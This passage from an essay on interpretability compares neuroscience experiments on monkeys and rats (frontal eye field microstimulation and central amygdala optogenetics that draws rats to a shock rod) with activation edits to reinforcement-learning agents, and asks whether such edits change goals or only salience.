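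Leathers describes an experiment by Balan and Gottlieb (2009), who inactivated the area on one side of the brain. Monkeys then responded less often and more slowly to pictures on the opposite side, but the size of the reward there did not change this effect. In the toy model, this looks more like a negative additive pull than a lower gain, because a lower gain would have impaired responses to valuable pictures more than responses to others.

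### Stimulating the frontal eye field

Recordings show what makes a neuron fire, but to find out what its firing does, researchers can stimulate neurons with a small electric current. This is the closest parallel in an animal to an activation edit.

The frontal eye field, an area near the front of the brain, controls eye movements. A strong enough current at one site makes the eyes jump to a particular place. Moore and Fallah, and Moore and Armstrong (2003), used currents too weak to move the eyes. In one task, monkeys had to notice when a target dimmed. *Playing the electric light orchestra* reports that they did better with stimulation when the target was in the stimulated site's response field.

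Moore and Armstrong also recorded neurons in V4, a visual area. Stimulation strengthened the responses of V4 neurons whose receptive fields matched the stimulated site and weakened the responses of neurons that responded to other places. According to *Top-Down Control of Visual Attention by the Prefrontal Cortex*, this effect occurred only when a visual stimulus was present. It was larger when there were distractors and when the stimulus was the kind the V4 neuron responded to best.

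This is how a gain should behave, since multiplying zero gives zero. The edit to channel 55, by contrast, draws the mouse to an empty square. But the V4 results concern a gain on visual signals, not on value. A neuron's preferred stimulus might be a line at a certain angle, which the monkey has no reason to like. To test for a gain on value, a researcher could stimulate the same site while the monkey chooses between pictures that predict rewards and pictures that predict penalties.

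The effect of stimulation also depends on the strength of the current. A strong current makes the eyes jump to a fixed place, while a weaker current at the same site acts as a gain on vision. A researcher who used only strong currents might therefore call the effect an additive pull. Similarly, setting channel 55 to nine times its natural value could have a different kind of effect from a modest increase.

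Better detection also doesn't show where the brain controls attention. *Microstimulation of visual area V4 improves visual stimulus detection* found that stimulating V4 itself improved detection. Xia, Chen and colleagues, in *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention*, report that the parietal cortex and the midbrain's superior colliculus have distinct causal roles when a stimulus attracts attention by itself.

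### Rats that approach what hurts them

Experiments on the central amygdala of rats give reason to doubt that an edit is a goal edit just because it attracts an animal to one object and not to others. The researchers use a virus to make neurons there sensitive to light, then activate them with a laser through an optical fibre. In control rats, the virus doesn't make the neurons light-sensitive, so the laser doesn't activate them.

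In earlier experiments, including one by Robinson, Warlow and Berridge in 2014, rats chose between two equal rewards, only one of which was paired with the laser. They pursued that one almost exclusively. *Corticotropin releasing factor (CRF) systems* reports a similar experiment in which the laser stimulated only neurons containing the signalling molecule CRF, in the amygdala or a connected region. Rats chose cocaine with the laser four times as often as the same cocaine without it, and would work twice as hard for it.

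In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) first let rats choose between sugar and cocaine. Control rats chose them about equally. Rats that received laser stimulation with one of the rewards chose that reward 87% of the time by the fourth day.

The researchers also tested whether the laser only made attractive things more attractive. They put a metal rod that gave electric shocks into the cage, and switched on the laser whenever the rat came within 2 centimetres of it. Control rats touched the rod once or twice, then kept away or tried to bury it. The stimulated rats kept returning, and received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Many of them chewed the rod.

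The rats still seemed to notice the danger during laser stimulation, whereas the edit to the CoinRun agent hid buzzsaws from it. They flinched at each shock, and when a block hid the rod, all five stimulated rats in that test climbed over the block, about five times per session. A rat that merely failed to notice the rod would have had no reason to seek it out. The researchers say the laser may have dulled mouth pain in a few rats, but they don't think this was the main cause.

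Neither salience edit in the toy model predicts the whole pattern.

| What came with the laser | Additive pull | Gain | What the rats did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar or cocaine | Attracts | Attracts | Pursued it |
| Rod without shocks, or wooden block | Attracts | No effect | Showed no extra interest |
| Rod with shocks | Attracts | Repels more | Approached it |
| Tone before an unavoidable shock | No clear prediction | More fear | Froze for longer |

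### Incentive salience

Warlow and colleagues attribute the attraction to incentive salience, which they also call "wanting". A target with incentive salience grabs attention, draws the animal towards it and prompts effort to reach it. Cues linked to the target can become attractive too. When poking their noses into a hole played a sound, the stimulated rats did so more than three times as often for a sound that had accompanied the rod as for one from their home cage.

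Despite its name, incentive salience is closer to the worth *w* in the toy model than to the pull or the gain. It belongs to a target rather than a location, and unlike salience as the earlier sections use the word, it includes the motivation to pursue that target.

The researchers distinguish "wanting" from "liking", the pleasure an animal gets. In an earlier study, stimulation made rats pursue sugar more but didn't increase the facial reactions that indicate they like the taste. The researchers also describe a fearful salience, which makes a target attract attention as a threat. They suggest that the tone produced fear because the shocks that followed it were stronger, inescapable and not confined to one place in the cage.

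A small change to the toy model reproduces the first three rows of the table. Suppose the laser adds an amount that depends on how much an object matters, whether it is good or bad:

new score = w + k × |w|

If k is 1.5, sugar goes from 2 to 5, the harmless rod stays at 0, and the shock rod goes from −2 to +1. The sign of the added term would have to depend on the situation to explain the freezing as well.

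An edit like this to the maze agent would get 0 on all four scores of the crossed design. It would add 3 to both cheese and a hazard, so the value score would be 3 − 3 = 0. The other three scores use only empty squares and keys, to which the edit would add nothing. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the edit had no effect, even though it would make the agent walk into hazards.

### Newer results

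In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the shock-rod experiment with more rats. The stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than two for control rats. Stimulating only neurons with D1 dopamine receptors was enough to produce this effect, but rats whose CRF neurons were stimulated avoided the rod much as control rats did.

In the cocaine experiment, stimulating CRF neurons strengthened the pursuit of a reward. These results fit a gain better than the D1 results do. A gain should also have made the rats avoid the rod more, but control rats already avoided it so thoroughly that an increase would be hard to detect.

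The 2025 study also weakens one argument from 2020. Only 7 of the 29 rats tested in 2020 would work for the laser alone, which suggested that the laser wasn't a reward in itself. In the new study, about 60% of the rats in the two groups attracted to the rod worked for the laser alone, so they might have approached the rod just to get the laser.

But the rats that wouldn't work for the laser took nearly as many shocks as those that would. The seven with all types of neuron stimulated averaged 14.5 shocks a day, compared with 16.9 for the others. The four with only D1 neurons stimulated averaged 13.8, compared with 17.1. These groups are too small to rule out that the laser's own appeal contributed. The harmless rod is also evidence against this explanation, but that evidence comes from the 2020 rats, most of which didn't find the laser rewarding.

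Stimulation doesn't override every preference. In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus of the amygdala*, rats drank from pairs of bottles containing alcohol, sugar water or bitter alcohol, and licking one bottle triggered laser stimulation. The stimulation biased their choices, but its effect depended on what they already preferred.

### Whether wanting is a goal

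An animal can thus pursue one specific target that harms it and that it doesn't seem to enjoy. If a goal must be something that is good for the animal or that the animal likes, then showing that an edit's effect is specific to one target doesn't establish a goal.

The laser's schedule also produced some of this specificity. The laser came on only near the rod, which is like editing the mouse's network only when the mouse approaches a key. An additive pull could look like a goal of reaching keys if a researcher kept moving it to the key's location. But the schedule can't be the whole explanation for the rats, because the same schedule didn't make a harmless rod attractive.

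One could reply that wanting is itself a goal, whether or not the animal likes what it gets. The rats' behaviour supports this, because they climbed over a new obstacle and worked for a sound in an unfamiliar chamber, showing the kind of flexibility that Abel and Ho expect of goals. The laser was presumably off while the rats climbed, since it came on only when they were within 2 centimetres of the rod.

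The attraction faded when Nguyen and Berridge switched the laser off for a day. Contacts with the rod fell to about 22% of their earlier level in one group and below 15% in the other, then rose again when they turned it back on. This doesn't refute the reply, because an activation edit also stops having an effect when the researcher stops applying it, even if the edit changes a goal.

It is less clear what the goal would be. Warlow and colleagues think that the rats wanted the rod, not the shocks. The rats sniffed it and sometimes held back a paw, as if to avoid being hurt. But a rod that gave no shocks didn't attract them, so the shocks must have contributed to its appeal. Moving the rod to another wall would show whether the rats want the rod or the place. Switching off the current after they had become attracted to the rod would show whether they keep pursuing it without the shocks.

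If "valuing" a target just means being disposed to seek it and overcome obstacles to reach it, the reply is right and the laser is a goal edit. But we can predict less from a goal in this sense than from a goal in the ordinary sense. We could expect the rat to find a way round a barrier, but not to give up when the outcome is bad, because these rats were still returning to the rod after about 20 shocks.
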